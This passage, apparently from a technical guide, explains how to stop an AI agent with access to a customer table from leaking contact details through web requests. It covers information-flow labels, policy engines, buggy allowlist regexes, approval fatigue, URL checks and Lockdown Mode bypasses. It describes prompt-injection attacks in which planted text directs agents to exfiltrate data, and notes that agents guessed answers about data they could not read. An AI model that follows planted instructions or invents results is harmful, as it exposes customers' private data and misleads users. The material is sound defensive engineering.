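Separate labels for the call and its arguments also allow more precise rules. Costa and colleagues describe a messaging tool that requires a trusted recipient but accepts a message containing untrusted text. For `fetch_url`, the firm could require the choice of website to be trusted and the search text to be public. A planted instruction could then affect the wording of a search but not where the agent sends it.

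### Answers of limited size

Sometimes the main model needs only one fact from the hidden text, such as whether a customer left because of price. In Fides, it can set the answer's type to yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text. The program can enforce the type with constrained decoding, which restricts a model's output to a given format. The answer's label then includes its type as well as its confidentiality and integrity.

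A policy can restrict short answers less than free text. For example, it might let the main model read a yes-or-no answer about a staff-only field and still make web requests afterward. This is a declassification, because the answer reveals something about the customer.

Costa and colleagues rank the types by how much information they can carry. With *n* possible answers, the most that one answer can carry is log₂ *n* bits:

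| Type of answer | Possible answers | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| One contact on a list of 2,000 | 2,000 | About 11 bits |
| A nine-digit identifier | 1 billion | About 30 bits |
| Text of any length | No limit | No limit |

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal personal data. Thirty of them are enough to determine a nine-digit customer number if each question halves the remaining possibilities. Eight answers that each pick one of 16 categories can also be enough. Someone who already has a list of the firm's 2,000 contacts needs only 11 yes-or-no answers to identify one of them.

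The firm therefore needs to limit how much repeated questions can reveal. The type label can't enforce that limit, because joining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so a context with 30 such answers has the same label as a context with one. A separate counter could add up the bits and block further answers when the total reaches a limit. With a limit of 8 bits per customer, the answers could narrow a nine-digit number from a billion possibilities to about four million. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) explains that quantitative information-flow control, the field that studies such limits, measures how much information gets out instead of treating leakage as all or nothing.

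The counter has to count every answer at its full capacity, whatever the question was. If the quarantined model receives a whole row and is asked whether the cancellation was about price, text planted in `cancel_reason` might make its answer depend on another field. Giving the model only `cancel_reason` removes that risk, but the bit limit still matters if the reason itself contains personal details.

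Bits are a poor measure of harm, though. A single bit can reveal whether a cancellation reason mentions the office manager's illness, which is far more sensitive than most of the table. A limit of 8 bits per customer would also allow a yes-or-no answer about each of 2,000 customers, and those answers could show exactly who left over price. The firm should approve the questions as well as count the bits, and set a limit for the whole session.

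### Fides on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which an attacker plants text to make the agent do something else. They ran the agents on GPT-4o and combined each user task with every injection task from the same setting. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against Fides, whose model could still choose to inspect a variable that contained planted text. With checks, none succeeded against any agent, including the basic one.

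"None" here means that no injection caused an action the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues reviewed the benchmark's results by hand and excluded some apparently successful attacks that a policy on tool calls isn't meant to stop, such as planted text that made the agent praise a particular hotel.

Since the checks alone stopped the attacks, the main benefit of hiding data is that the agent can complete more tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

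| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On Slack tasks, the checks make the basic agent complete fewer tasks, and Fides recovers more than a third of that loss. Averaged over the four settings, Fides's completion rate is 8 percentage points higher than that of the basic agent with checks. Travel is the exception. The checks don't lower the basic agent's completion rate there, because the policy allows many travel tools to run after the agent has read untrusted text, while GPT-4o sometimes mishandles Fides's variables.

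With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the average advantage grew to 16 points, and Fides completed 54.3% of Slack tasks. Both models are old, and the CaMeL results suggest that a current model would handle variables better. Some failures are unavoidable, though, because more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, and many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy is supposed to prevent.

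Agents also guessed when they couldn't read the data. In one banking task, the agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift, but the payment descriptions were hidden. It picked the only payment dated 1 January, and the benchmark counted the answer as correct. In the analyst's report, a plausible guess about why Brandt Logistics cancelled would be worse than a blank. The program should fill in the reasons from the variables, so the model has no chance to make them up.

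The test's more important limitation for the warehouse is that Costa and colleagues created variables only for untrusted data and relied on the policy checks to protect confidential data. They also didn't use constrained answers. The 47.6% therefore measures how much work an agent can do when untrusted text is hidden. With customers' contact details hidden, an agent might do more or less than that, depending on how often it needs to read them.

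### Permissions for each item and recipient

Stanley and colleagues' own system, GAAP, tracks each private item separately and records which outside parties may receive it, rather than sorting data into levels such as `public` and `staff`. For the analyst's firm, one record could allow `search.example` to receive company names, and another could forbid it to receive email addresses.

In GAAP, as in CaMeL, the model writes a program. The model receives only the names of private items, such as "date of birth", and GAAP keeps the values in its own database. GAAP analyses the program to find which items could reach each tool call. When a call would send an item to an outside party, GAAP checks for a matching permission. If there is none, it prompts the user and can save the answer for next time.

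GAAP is designed for cases where an attacker may control the model, its provider and even the prompt. It treats the provider as another outside party, so the model can read a private value only if the user permits it. The user has to trust GAAP's code and the descriptions of what each tool sends and returns. GAAP guarantees only confidentiality, so a planted instruction could still make the agent delete a file. It also doesn't protect an email address that the analyst types into the question.

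Because the user can release intermediate results to the model, GAAP can complete some tasks that CaMeL can't. For example, if the analyst asks GAAP to carry out the instructions in a file, a first program reads the file, and GAAP prompts the analyst for permission to show the contents to the model. If the analyst agrees, the model writes a second program, and GAAP continues to track the file's contents in it. If the analyst refuses, the task can't go ahead.

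GAAP also logs what each outside party has received. Suppose the firm gave Maria Okafor's email address to a data-enrichment service in March. When the agent queries that service in June, GAAP treats the reply as possibly containing the address and checks for permission before sending any of the reply to `search.example`.

Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP on 20 tasks with three planted attacks, none of which got private data out. One attack told the agent to give the user's Social Security number wherever it would have given the user's phone number. This attack was possible in only two of the tasks, but in both it got past a model reviewing the tool calls and a system that used a model to write the policies. A nine-digit number in an email can pass for a phone number, but GAAP identifies the number by the stored item it came from. It would also recognise an email address that the agent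 had put in a field called `company`.

GAAP completed 76.0% of these tasks, compared with 81.0% for an unprotected agent. On AgentDojo it completed 64.6%, the same as CaMeL with one attempt. GAAP took 13% longer than the unprotected agent but cost less to run, because the model didn't have to process a growing conversation again at every step. It interrupted the user 39 times over the 20 tasks. Saved permissions reduce the interruptions over time, and a company could have an administrator set most of these permissions in advance.

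GAAP would need some changes to work with the warehouse. Stanley and colleagues designed it for a personal assistant that handles one user's data, and by default it treats the output of a tool call as a single private item. It would therefore prompt for permission to send warehouse results to `search.example` without distinguishing the company name from the email address. The firm would have to add tracking for individual columns.

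### Variables in Microsoft Agent Framework

In 2026, Microsoft added a version of Fides to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, as an experimental Python module. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes how the module labels tool results, checks tool calls and can send hidden text to a quarantined model.

The module has three confidentiality levels: public, private and `user_identity`, which is for personal data and credentials. The firm could block the leak by giving the contact details the highest level and setting `fetch_url` to accept only public data. But according to Microsoft's documentation, the module automatically hides only untrusted results. If the firm labels the contact details as trusted, they go straight into the main model's context, and the module then also blocks the search for Brandt Logistics.

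If customers typed in their own contact details, the firm could accurately label those fields untrusted, and the module would hide them. The `query_warehouse` code would have to return each field as a separate item with its own label. The firm should also test whether a hidden item still raises the context's confidentiality label, because a raised label would block the company search again.

Microsoft's documentation and its announcement both say that the module treats unlabelled tool results as public by default, though they disagree on whether it treats them as trusted. If nobody labels the warehouse's results, the module will therefore let the agent send customers' email addresses to any website. Developers can change the default to private, and should do so for any agent that can read a customer table.

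In its 2026 account of this work, Microsoft lists two future directions: hiding confidential fields while showing the rest of a result, and using constrained answers to extract information from those fields. For now, a firm that wants to show the model `Brandt Logistics` but hide the email address beside it has to write that step itself.

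## Rules that allow or block a tool call

Labels and variables record what each proposed call contains, and the policy engine uses that record to decide whether the call may run. It should allow the search for Brandt Logistics and stop the one that includes Maria Okafor's email address. Small choices in how the firm writes the rules can make the engine allow calls it should stop. A rule that Microsoft published as an example would let the email address out if the firm adapted it to web requests, and a published example from an open-source engine misses outside recipients whose domain begins with "a".

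### What the engine receives and returns

*Agentao* (2026), a paper about a program for running agents, defines the policy engine as a function. In simplified form:

```
decide(tool, arguments, state, policy) = allow, ask or block
```

The tool and its arguments come from the model's proposed call. The state includes anything else the rules need, such as the context label, the user's identity and the agent's earlier calls. Agentao checks absolute prohibitions before any other rule, so a broad permission added later can't override them.

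Some engines can also change a call before they release it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, which can add a credential to a web request on the server side. An engine could similarly redact a request, deleting Maria Okafor's details and sending only `Brandt Logistics`. This works well if each part of the request has its own label. If the model wrote the whole web address as free text, the engine has to find the personal details itself and may miss some.

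It is often simpler to block the call and tell the model why, so it can propose a search without the contact. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes an engine that returns the rules a call failed, along with a hint. The engine in *Sapien* (2026) also adds the rules to the agent's context in advance, so the agent can take them into account when planning.

The check runs after the model proposes a call and before the tool starts. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every relevant call passes through the engine and the engine receives accurate facts. FORGE therefore waits until its record includes everything that led to the call. Without that wait, a web request could go out before the record showed that the agent had read the customer table.

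In customer-service tests, FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond. Blocked calls add more time because the agent then has to try something else. In a small test with planted instructions, runs with FORGE took 35% to 104% longer than runs without it.

The engine also needs a default decision for calls that no rule covers. In FORGE, whoever deploys the engine chooses this default, and a rule that blocks a call overrides one that allows it. LEANGUARD's checks fail if the data they need is missing or malformed. The default should be to block calls if the agent can read a customer table.

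### Rules about the order of calls

Invariant Guardrails is an open-source rule engine that sits between an agent and its model or tools. Snyk, a larger security company, has acquired its maker, Invariant Labs (Snyk, 2025). Each rule describes a pattern of events to stop. The `->` operator connects two events in the agent's history.

According to Invariant Labs' *Dataflow Rules*, the arrow (`->`) matches when one event comes after another, with any number of steps between them, while `~>` matches only if the events are adjacent. The arrow tests order, so a match doesn't establish that the later call used the earlier data. In one example, an arrow rule blocks every email after the user has written a message containing the word "send", whatever the email contains. An older description by Invariant Labs says only that data from the first call "can flow" into the second.

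Like the labelled loop, this errs on the side of caution. Here is a rule for the analyst's agent, using the syntax in Invariant Labs' *Advanced Guardrails*:

```
from invariant.detectors import pii

raise "Outside request after reading personal data" if:
    (rows: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    rows is tool:query_warehouse
    any(pii(rows.content))
    call is tool:fetch_url
    not match("https://intranet[.]example/", call.function.arguments.url)
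```

The rule blocks requests to any web address outside `intranet.example`, the firm's own site, once a warehouse result has contained personal data. It stops the request with Maria Okafor's email address. It also stops the search for Brandt Logistics, so it over-taints as the labelled loop does. If the agent first queries only the company names, it can still look them up, provided the detector doesn't wrongly flag "Pell" as a person's name.

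The rule has two weaknesses that labels avoid. It depends on a detector to recognise personal data, although the warehouse already has a column called `email`. It also matches only events in the recorded history. If the agent saves the rows to a file and a later session opens that file, the later session's history contains no warehouse query. A label stored with the file would still apply.

Rules can also compare values across steps. In another Invariant Labs example, an agent that has read an email may then write only to that email's sender. Order rules can express other conditions that labels can't, such as a limit on how often the agent may call a tool. LEANGUARD can restrict such conditions to a time window or to events about the same customer or order. Costa and colleagues' labelled loop could also keep a history, so that one policy could combine label rules and order rules.

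A single list of events is a poor record when several agents run at once. Suppose one agent reads the cancellations table while another, which has received none of the rows, checks a competitor's public price list. If the price check comes later in the list, the arrow rule blocks it. FORGE instead records a graph, which links one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. A model's message depends on everything in the conversation it received. The graph gives the same result as the list for one agent with one conversation, but in the two-agent example the price check has no link to the cancellations table, so the rule allows it.

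FORGE's rules use Datalog, a language for database queries. One of them is:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The rule blocks an action *a* if it sends data outside and depends on both untrusted content (`Tainted`) and sensitive data (`HasSecret`). Other rules pass `Tainted` and `HasSecret` along the links in the graph. The three conditions closely match Willison's lethal trifecta, so the rule has the same limitation. If the rows are trusted and the agent hasn't yet opened a web page, `Tainted(a)` is false and the rule allows the request with Maria Okafor's email address. The firm could delete the `Tainted` condition, but the rule would then also block the company search.

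On AgentDojo, 14.1% of attacks succeeded against an agent that repeated the user's request after each step. Adding FORGE's rules reduced this to 0.9%. Without attacks, the agent completed 62.5% of tasks with FORGE's rules, 33.2% under an information-flow policy, and 83.7% with no rules. The attack results cover planted instructions, not the agent's own mistakes.

### A rule that misses some outside addresses

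Invariant Labs announced Guardrails with a rule meant to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the user's inbox. The rule identifies outside recipients with this pattern:

```
.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*
```

The pattern is a regular expression, a notation for describing text. Its author evidently wanted to match any address that doesn't end in `ourcompany.com`. But square brackets match a single character, and a caret just inside them means "any character except these". The pattern therefore matches an address only if the first character after the @ sign is not one of o, u, r, c, m, p, a, n, y, a full stop or a dollar sign.

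| Recipient | First character of the domain | Does the rule stop the email? |
|---|---|---|
| `ann@ourcompany.com` | o | No, correctly |
| `m.okafor@brandt.example` | b | Yes, correctly |
| `tom@pelljoinery.example` | p | No, though the recipient is outside |
| `info@acme.example` | a | No, though the recipient is outside |

A developer who tested the rule only with Maria Okafor's address would conclude that it worked. The project's package page for version 0.3.5, Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, contains the same pattern.

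Another rule in the announcement uses a better pattern, `^(?!.*@ourcompany.com$).*$`, which matches any text that doesn't end with the company's domain. It gives the right answer for all four recipients. If the email tool accepts several recipients in one piece of text, the pattern checks only the end of the list, so the tool should split the list and check each recipient separately.

A rule in Invariant Labs' *Securing Agents with Rules* can treat an outside address as internal. It accepts recipients that match `.*@company.com`, but the matching function allows extra text after the pattern. An address at `company.com.other.example` would therefore pass, even though `other.example` belongs to someone else.

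Web addresses have more parts than email addresses and are easier to parse incorrectly. The policy engine should extract the host with the same standard parser that the program making the request uses, because two parsers can extract different hosts from the same unusual address. It should then compare the whole host with the firm's list.

A rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) makes this point about its own rules and recommends tests that cover every rule, scenarios written by independent authors, and mutation tests. In a mutation test, a developer deliberately breaks a rule and checks whether any test fails. If Maria Okafor were the only outside recipient in the tests, the developer could replace the better email pattern with the faulty one and every test would still pass, which would show that the tests need more addresses.

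Firms that use a language model to translate their written policy into rules also need to check the translation. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy has a rule and that every rule is based on the policy.

### Fides's two policies

Label rules don't have to recognise an email address, because the label already records who may read it. Costa and colleagues give two policies for Fides:

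- **Trusted action.** A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Permitted flow.** A call may send data only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. If *R* is the set of people who can read the channel and *S* is the set allowed to read the data, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*.

For an email, *R* is the list of recipients. For `fetch_url`, it is the website's operator and anyone else with access to the logs. The firm can't list those people, so it has to treat the channel as public and allow only public data.

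The policies stop different things. Suppose the cancellation reasons come from a fixed menu, so that the whole warehouse result is trusted:

| Proposed request | Context | Trusted action alone | Permitted flow alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted instruction asks for the contact's email address | untrusted, staff | Block | Block |
| A planted instruction asks for a harmless public page | untrusted, public | Block | Allow |
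| The model adds the contact's email address to improve its search | trusted, staff | Allow | Block |
| The analyst asks the agent to look up the contacts online | trusted, staff | Allow | Block |

Permitted flow blocks all three leaks. It lets planted text affect which public pages the agent opens, but the request can't contain staff-only data.

Trusted action alone does not block the two leaks that involve no attacker. Costa and colleagues call it a form of robust declassification, meaning that untrusted data can't cause a release. They say that when an agent in a trusted context sends data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, the release "can be assumed to be intentional". That assumption is too strong for the warehouse, where nobody intended to send the contact's email address to `search.example`. They also note in their threat model that models make mistakes even when all the data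 is trusted.

### Microsoft's example in Rego

Microsoft publishes an example policy in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent rule engine. The policy covers a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. It works roughly like this:

```
if the context is trusted:
    allow
otherwise, if every channel member may read the message:
    allow
otherwise:
    ask the user, and list the members who may not read it
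```

To apply the second condition, the engine calls another tool that returns the channel's current members. This is useful because a list written into the policy would soon be out of date. A final branch denies the call, presumably for cases where the engine can't compute the list.

The first branch causes the problem because it allows the message whenever the context is trusted, without checking who can read the message. Suppose the firm adapts the policy for `fetch_url`, and the agent has read the trusted warehouse rows but no web pages. If the model adds Maria Okafor's email address to its search, the engine releases the request because the context is still trusted. The engine would ask before releasing the same request if the agent had already opened an untrusted page.

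Microsoft's email example has the same problem. Marco, who is not allowed to see the sales figures, asks about them with no malicious intent. If the firm labelled emails from colleagues as trusted, this kind of email policy would let the agent send him the figures.

For personal data, the check on readers has to come first and apply in every context. The integrity label can then determine whether a person may make an exception:

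```
if every recipient may read the data:
    allow
otherwise, if the context is trusted:
    ask someone with authority to release the data
otherwise:
    block
```

Planted text can no longer bring up a request for release, and the model's own mistake leads to a question at worst.

### Defaults for tools without a policy

Writing a policy for every tool takes time, and an agent may have dozens of tools. MCP servers can describe each tool with a few yes-or-no annotations, including whether it only reads data, whether it makes destructive changes and whether it reaches outside systems. Microsoft suggests three defaults based on them:

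- Allow a read-only tool that doesn't reach outside systems.
- Allow a read-only tool that does reach outside systems only if all its arguments are public.
- Ask a person before running a destructive tool.

`query_warehouse` fits the first description and `fetch_url` the second, so these defaults would stop the leak without a custom rule.

According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), a tool with no annotations is treated as destructive, able to modify data and open to the outside world. Under Microsoft's defaults, a person would have to approve every call to it, which is inconvenient but safe.

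The annotations are only hints, and the standard requires clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. If a web-search tool were wrongly marked as not reaching outside systems, the engine would run it with any arguments. The firm should therefore set the annotations itself for every tool its warehouse agent can use.

### Who may release data

A person who approves a request containing staff-only data declassifies that data, so the firm has to decide who may give this approval. The analyst is allowed to read every contact's email address, but permission to read data doesn't include permission to publish it. A sensible policy would let a named data owner release business details and allow contact details to go only to companies with a contract to receive them.

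Each approval should cover sending specific values to a specific recipient once. If the model changes the recipient's address afterwards, the engine should require a new approval. A general permission to release the `email` column for the rest of the session would also allow later releases made by mistake.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reaches a similar conclusion. It presents Prudentia, an agent built on Fides that lets a user endorse untrusted data, so that the program relabels it as trusted. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. The researchers left out an equivalent for confidentiality because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. Endorsing the cancellation reasons would make them trusted, but still restricted to staff.

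The person also needs enough information to decide. Microsoft recommends that dialogs show where untrusted data came from, what the agent would share and with whom. For the analyst's agent, a useful dialog might contain:

```
Recipient:         search.example (outside the company, no contract)
Staff-only data:   Maria Okafor               from contact_name
                   m.okafor@brandt.example    from email
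Public data:       Brandt Logistics           from company_name
Agent has read:    warehouse rows, no web pages
```

The program should write the dialog's text from the labels and the decoded web address. If the model wrote it, the dialog might give the reason for the search and omit the email address, and planted text could influence the wording. Showing the raw web address is also unhelpful, since few people will notice an email address with `%40` in the middle.

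This dialog needs a label for each part of the request. In the plain labelled loop, the program has only one label, staff-only, for the whole request. It could search the decoded address for values from the query result, but it would miss any that the model had reworded.

### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

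In an experiment described in the same article, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than an analyst handling real customers' data. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, requiring approval for every company search would be a poor safeguard. If the analyst's agent looked up 2,000 companies and ten of the searches contained contact details, someone who caught 5% of such searches would probably let nine or ten through.

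Users do pay attention to some questions. When Claude Code asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. The analyst's agent could likewise ask once, before it starts, whether it may send the names of the 2,000 companies to `search.example`.

Anthropic's automated check is a classifier that still misses some dangerous actions. It is designed never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside. The analyst's firm should also block tool calls that send contact details outside, without asking for approval. Asking is better suited to actions that a reasonable person might approve.

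### Measuring how often an agent has to ask

Tests of label rules usually report how many tasks an agent can complete without breaking a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that this is an unfair comparison, because in practice an agent without such rules would ask a person before each consequential action. It introduces two measures:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of approvals an agent needs in the tasks it completes.
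- **TCR@*k*** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each.

TCR@0 counts only tasks that the agent completes on its own, while TCR@∞ allows unlimited approvals. In Costa and colleagues' comparison, the basic agent's score with checks was its TCR@0, and its score without checks was its TCR@∞.

Prudentia tries to reduce the number of approvals needed by telling the model about the rules. It includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and gives the model the current context label. Before reading a hidden variable, the model has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

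These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic with label rules | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in approvals comes from label rules and hidden variables, and Prudentia adds little with this model. But with o4-mini, Prudentia needs 19.2 approvals compared with 36.8 for Fides, though it completes slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a set of browser tasks with planted instructions, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. But the only user tasks were commenting on a post and upvoting it, which the agent can do without reading any untrusted text.

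The counts cover only successful runs and are based on the assumption that a person would approve every request. The policies were designed to stop planted instructions, and the threat model excludes the AI model's own misunderstandings. A tool that sends data can qualify under either trusted action or permitted flow, so a trusted context is enough to avoid a question. A firm that enforces permitted flow in every context should expect more blocked calls or more questions than these counts show.

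### A rule set for the analyst's agent

The rules below assume that the agent keeps restricted fields in variables and that `fetch_url` takes the site and the search text as separate arguments. They need a third confidentiality label, `contact`, for names and email addresses. Staff may read data with this label, but nobody can release it through a dialog. Microsoft's Agent Framework makes a similar distinction between private data and `user_identity`.

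The engine applies the first line that fits:

```
any call
    the tool is not listed below, or a label is missing    block

query_warehouse(sql)
    sql only reads, and only from approved tables           allow
    anything else                                           block

add_to_report(text)
    everyone who can open the report may read the text      allow
    anything else                                           block

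fetch_url(site, q)
    the host in site is not on the firm's list              block
    site or q is labelled contact                           block
    site and q are both public                              allow
    site is public, q is staff, the context is trusted      ask the data owner
    anything else                                           block
```

The line that blocks contact details is redundant for now, because the last line would block them anyway. It would keep them blocked if someone later changed the rules, for example by extending the data owner's authority to all restricted data.

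The firm should run the following tests whenever it changes a rule. In each `fetch_url` call, the site is `https://search.example/companies` unless the table gives another.

| Proposed call | Context label | Expected decision |
|---|---|---|
| `query_warehouse` with a query that selects all four columns | trusted, public | Allow: the program hides the restricted fields |
| `query_warehouse` with a query that deletes rows | trusted, public | Block |
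| `fetch_url` with `q=#row1.company_name` | trusted, public | Allow |
| `fetch_url` with `q=#row1.email` | trusted, public | Block |
| `fetch_url` with the company name and email address combined | trusted, public | Block: the combined label is `contact` |
| `fetch_url` with the company name, to `search.example.other.example` | trusted, public | Block: a different host |
| `fetch_url` with `q=#row1.company_name`, after the model has read a web page | untrusted, public | Allow |
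| `fetch_url` with `q=#row1.cancel_reason` | trusted, public | Ask the data owner |
| The same call, after the model has read a web page | untrusted, public | Block |
| `fetch_url` with the company name, after the model has read the contact's email address | untrusted, contact | Block: the model writes the site, which gets the context label |
| `fetch_url` with a field that has no label | trusted, public | Block |
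| `add_to_report` with `text=#row1.email` | trusted, public | Allow |
| `send_email` with any arguments | trusted, public | Block: not listed |
| `fetch_url` with an email address that the analyst typed into the question | trusted, public | Block |

With the first branch of Microsoft's example at the top of the `fetch_url` rules, the engine would allow the two searches that contain the email address from the warehouse, and both tests would fail.

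The rules as written fail the final test because the loop labels the analyst's own words as public. To catch an email address the analyst types, the firm has to inspect the text of the request.

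## Checking the destination and content of a web request

Checks on the request itself test which host will receive it or what text its address contains. They don't depend on labels, so they apply equally to data from the warehouse, the analyst or a planted instruction. A program can decide exactly whether a host is on a list, but deciding whether text reveals something about a customer is much harder.

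### Host allowlists

A host allowlist lists the hosts that `fetch_url` may contact, and the program refuses requests to all others. Docker's fetch tool for agents includes one, and Docker calls it the strongest guarantee against accidental exfiltration.

An allowlist guarantees that nobody can make the agent send data to an unlisted server, but it doesn't restrict what the agent sends to listed ones. If the firm lists `search.example`, a request that leaks contact details to it still goes through. The allowlist would be enough by itself only if every server on it were entitled to receive those details.

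A site where anyone can open an account and receive messages or files is a poor choice for the list of allowed hosts, because the person receiving the data there may be an outsider.

A blocklist of known bad hosts is weaker because it allows every host that nobody has reported. According to *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), Anthropic's coding agent checked each host with an Anthropic server before fetching a page, probably against a list of forbidden domains. A reputable online directory would pass this check. The agent also limited web addresses to about 2,000 characters, which leaves room for dozens of email addresses.

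Strict allowlists limit what users can do. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues that people need far more than a handful of popular sites. This is less of a problem for an agent that only looks up companies in a few directories.

### Redirects

A web server can answer a request with a redirect, a response that gives another address. Most software for fetching pages follows redirects automatically. If the policy engine checks only the first address, a request can start at a host on the list and end at one that isn't. OpenAI gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites is not a complete defence.

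The second host may also receive the search text, because the first server can copy it into the new address. When a redirect leads to another host, Docker's tool drops the headers its operator configured, such as login credentials, but it doesn't remove an email address from the query string.

In the 2025 description, Claude Code followed redirects within the same host automatically. For a redirect to another host, it returned the new address to the agent, which had to make a second tool call to continue. The analyst's firm should do the same so that the policy engine checks the new host against the list.

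This doesn't undo the first request. If that request contained Maria Okafor's email address, `search.example` already has it.

### Addresses that are already public

OpenAI's main check tests the whole web address. The company runs a crawler, a program that explores the public web and records the addresses it finds, with no access to anyone's conversations. If the agent tries to open an address that the crawler has already recorded, ChatGPT opens it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning first.

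An address that was on the public web before the conversation is very unlikely to contain data from that conversation. The address with Maria Okafor's name and email would not match any of these public addresses, so the check would stop the request.

The company search would probably fail as well. The model composes `https://search.example/companies?q=Brandt%20Logistics` by filling in a search form, and a crawler is unlikely to have recorded that exact address. A directory with a permanent page for each company would suit this check better, because the agent could open Brandt Logistics's page without composing an address.

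The check also covers less than it may appear to:

- Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* notes that ChatGPT treats an address as safe for the session if the user typed it. If the analyst pasted in a web address containing a contact's email, the check would pass it.
- The agent's choice among known addresses can still reveal a little information. Embrace The Red suggests storing responses for a few minutes or preventing repeat visits within a session to limit this.
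- Each product has to use the check. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but for a time the Mac and iPhone apps lacked it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and says it is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. In March 2026, the mechanism covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, the mode that Radware attacked in ShadowLeak.

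Some websites ask OpenAI not to index them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* says that ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. If `search.example` were one of them, the analyst would have to confirm every company lookup.

Anthropic uses a different list. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may open only addresses that the user has provided or that earlier searches and fetches have returned. This approach needs no crawler and works for new pages. But outsiders write web pages, so they partly control which addresses are on the list. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a flaw in this design in July 2026. An independent index is safer in this respect because nothing in the session adds addresses to it.

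Anthropic acknowledges a remaining risk and advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. If exfiltration is a concern, Anthropic suggests turning the tool off or adding an allowlist.

A firm can't check a search query by looking it up in either kind of list, because a query is almost always new text. If the firm restricts `fetch_url` but gives the agent a separate search tool, the agent can still send out Maria Okafor's email address in a query.

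### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off live browsing. The agent can read only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts in June. It is still available, but access depends on the account and the administrator's settings, according to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*.

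In a workspace that the firm manages, the administrator chooses which apps to allow, so the warehouse could stay connected. The agent could then read the cancellations and look for stored pages about Brandt Logistics, though those pages might be old or missing. If it requested the address containing the contact's details, `search.example` would receive nothing.

Other connected apps could still send data out. OpenAI recommends against any app action that writes data unless the administrator can confirm that a malicious person won't see the result. This is close to the permitted-flow policy in Fides, but the administrator does the check in advance.

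Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network settings. Developers can give Codex a host allowlist and restrict the HTTP methods it may use. Allowing only GET requests wouldn't stop the leak in the example, because that leak uses a GET request.

OpenAI describes the restrictions as deterministic, meaning they hold whatever the model decides. But the company doesn't guarantee that exfiltration is impossible, since data may get out through enabled apps or unforeseen combinations of features. Researchers at the security company Check Point found such a route through another feature of the app, and OpenAI closed it on 18 September, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). The analyst's firm should therefore list everything in the application that can reach the network, including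 previews and images, and put the same check in front of each.

Willison (2026) infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. This seems right. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, but it was made for cases like an agent with access to a customer table.

### Patterns and entropy

The simplest content check searches the URL of each outgoing request for text that looks like personal data. It decodes any percent-encoded characters, then applies a pattern for email addresses, which finds `m.okafor@brandt.example` in the leaking request and nothing in the company search. The pattern also matches an email address that the analyst typed.

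But the pattern matches only text shaped like an email address, so it would miss the name `Maria Okafor` if it appeared without one. It would also block `info@brandt.example`, Brandt Logistics's public contact address.

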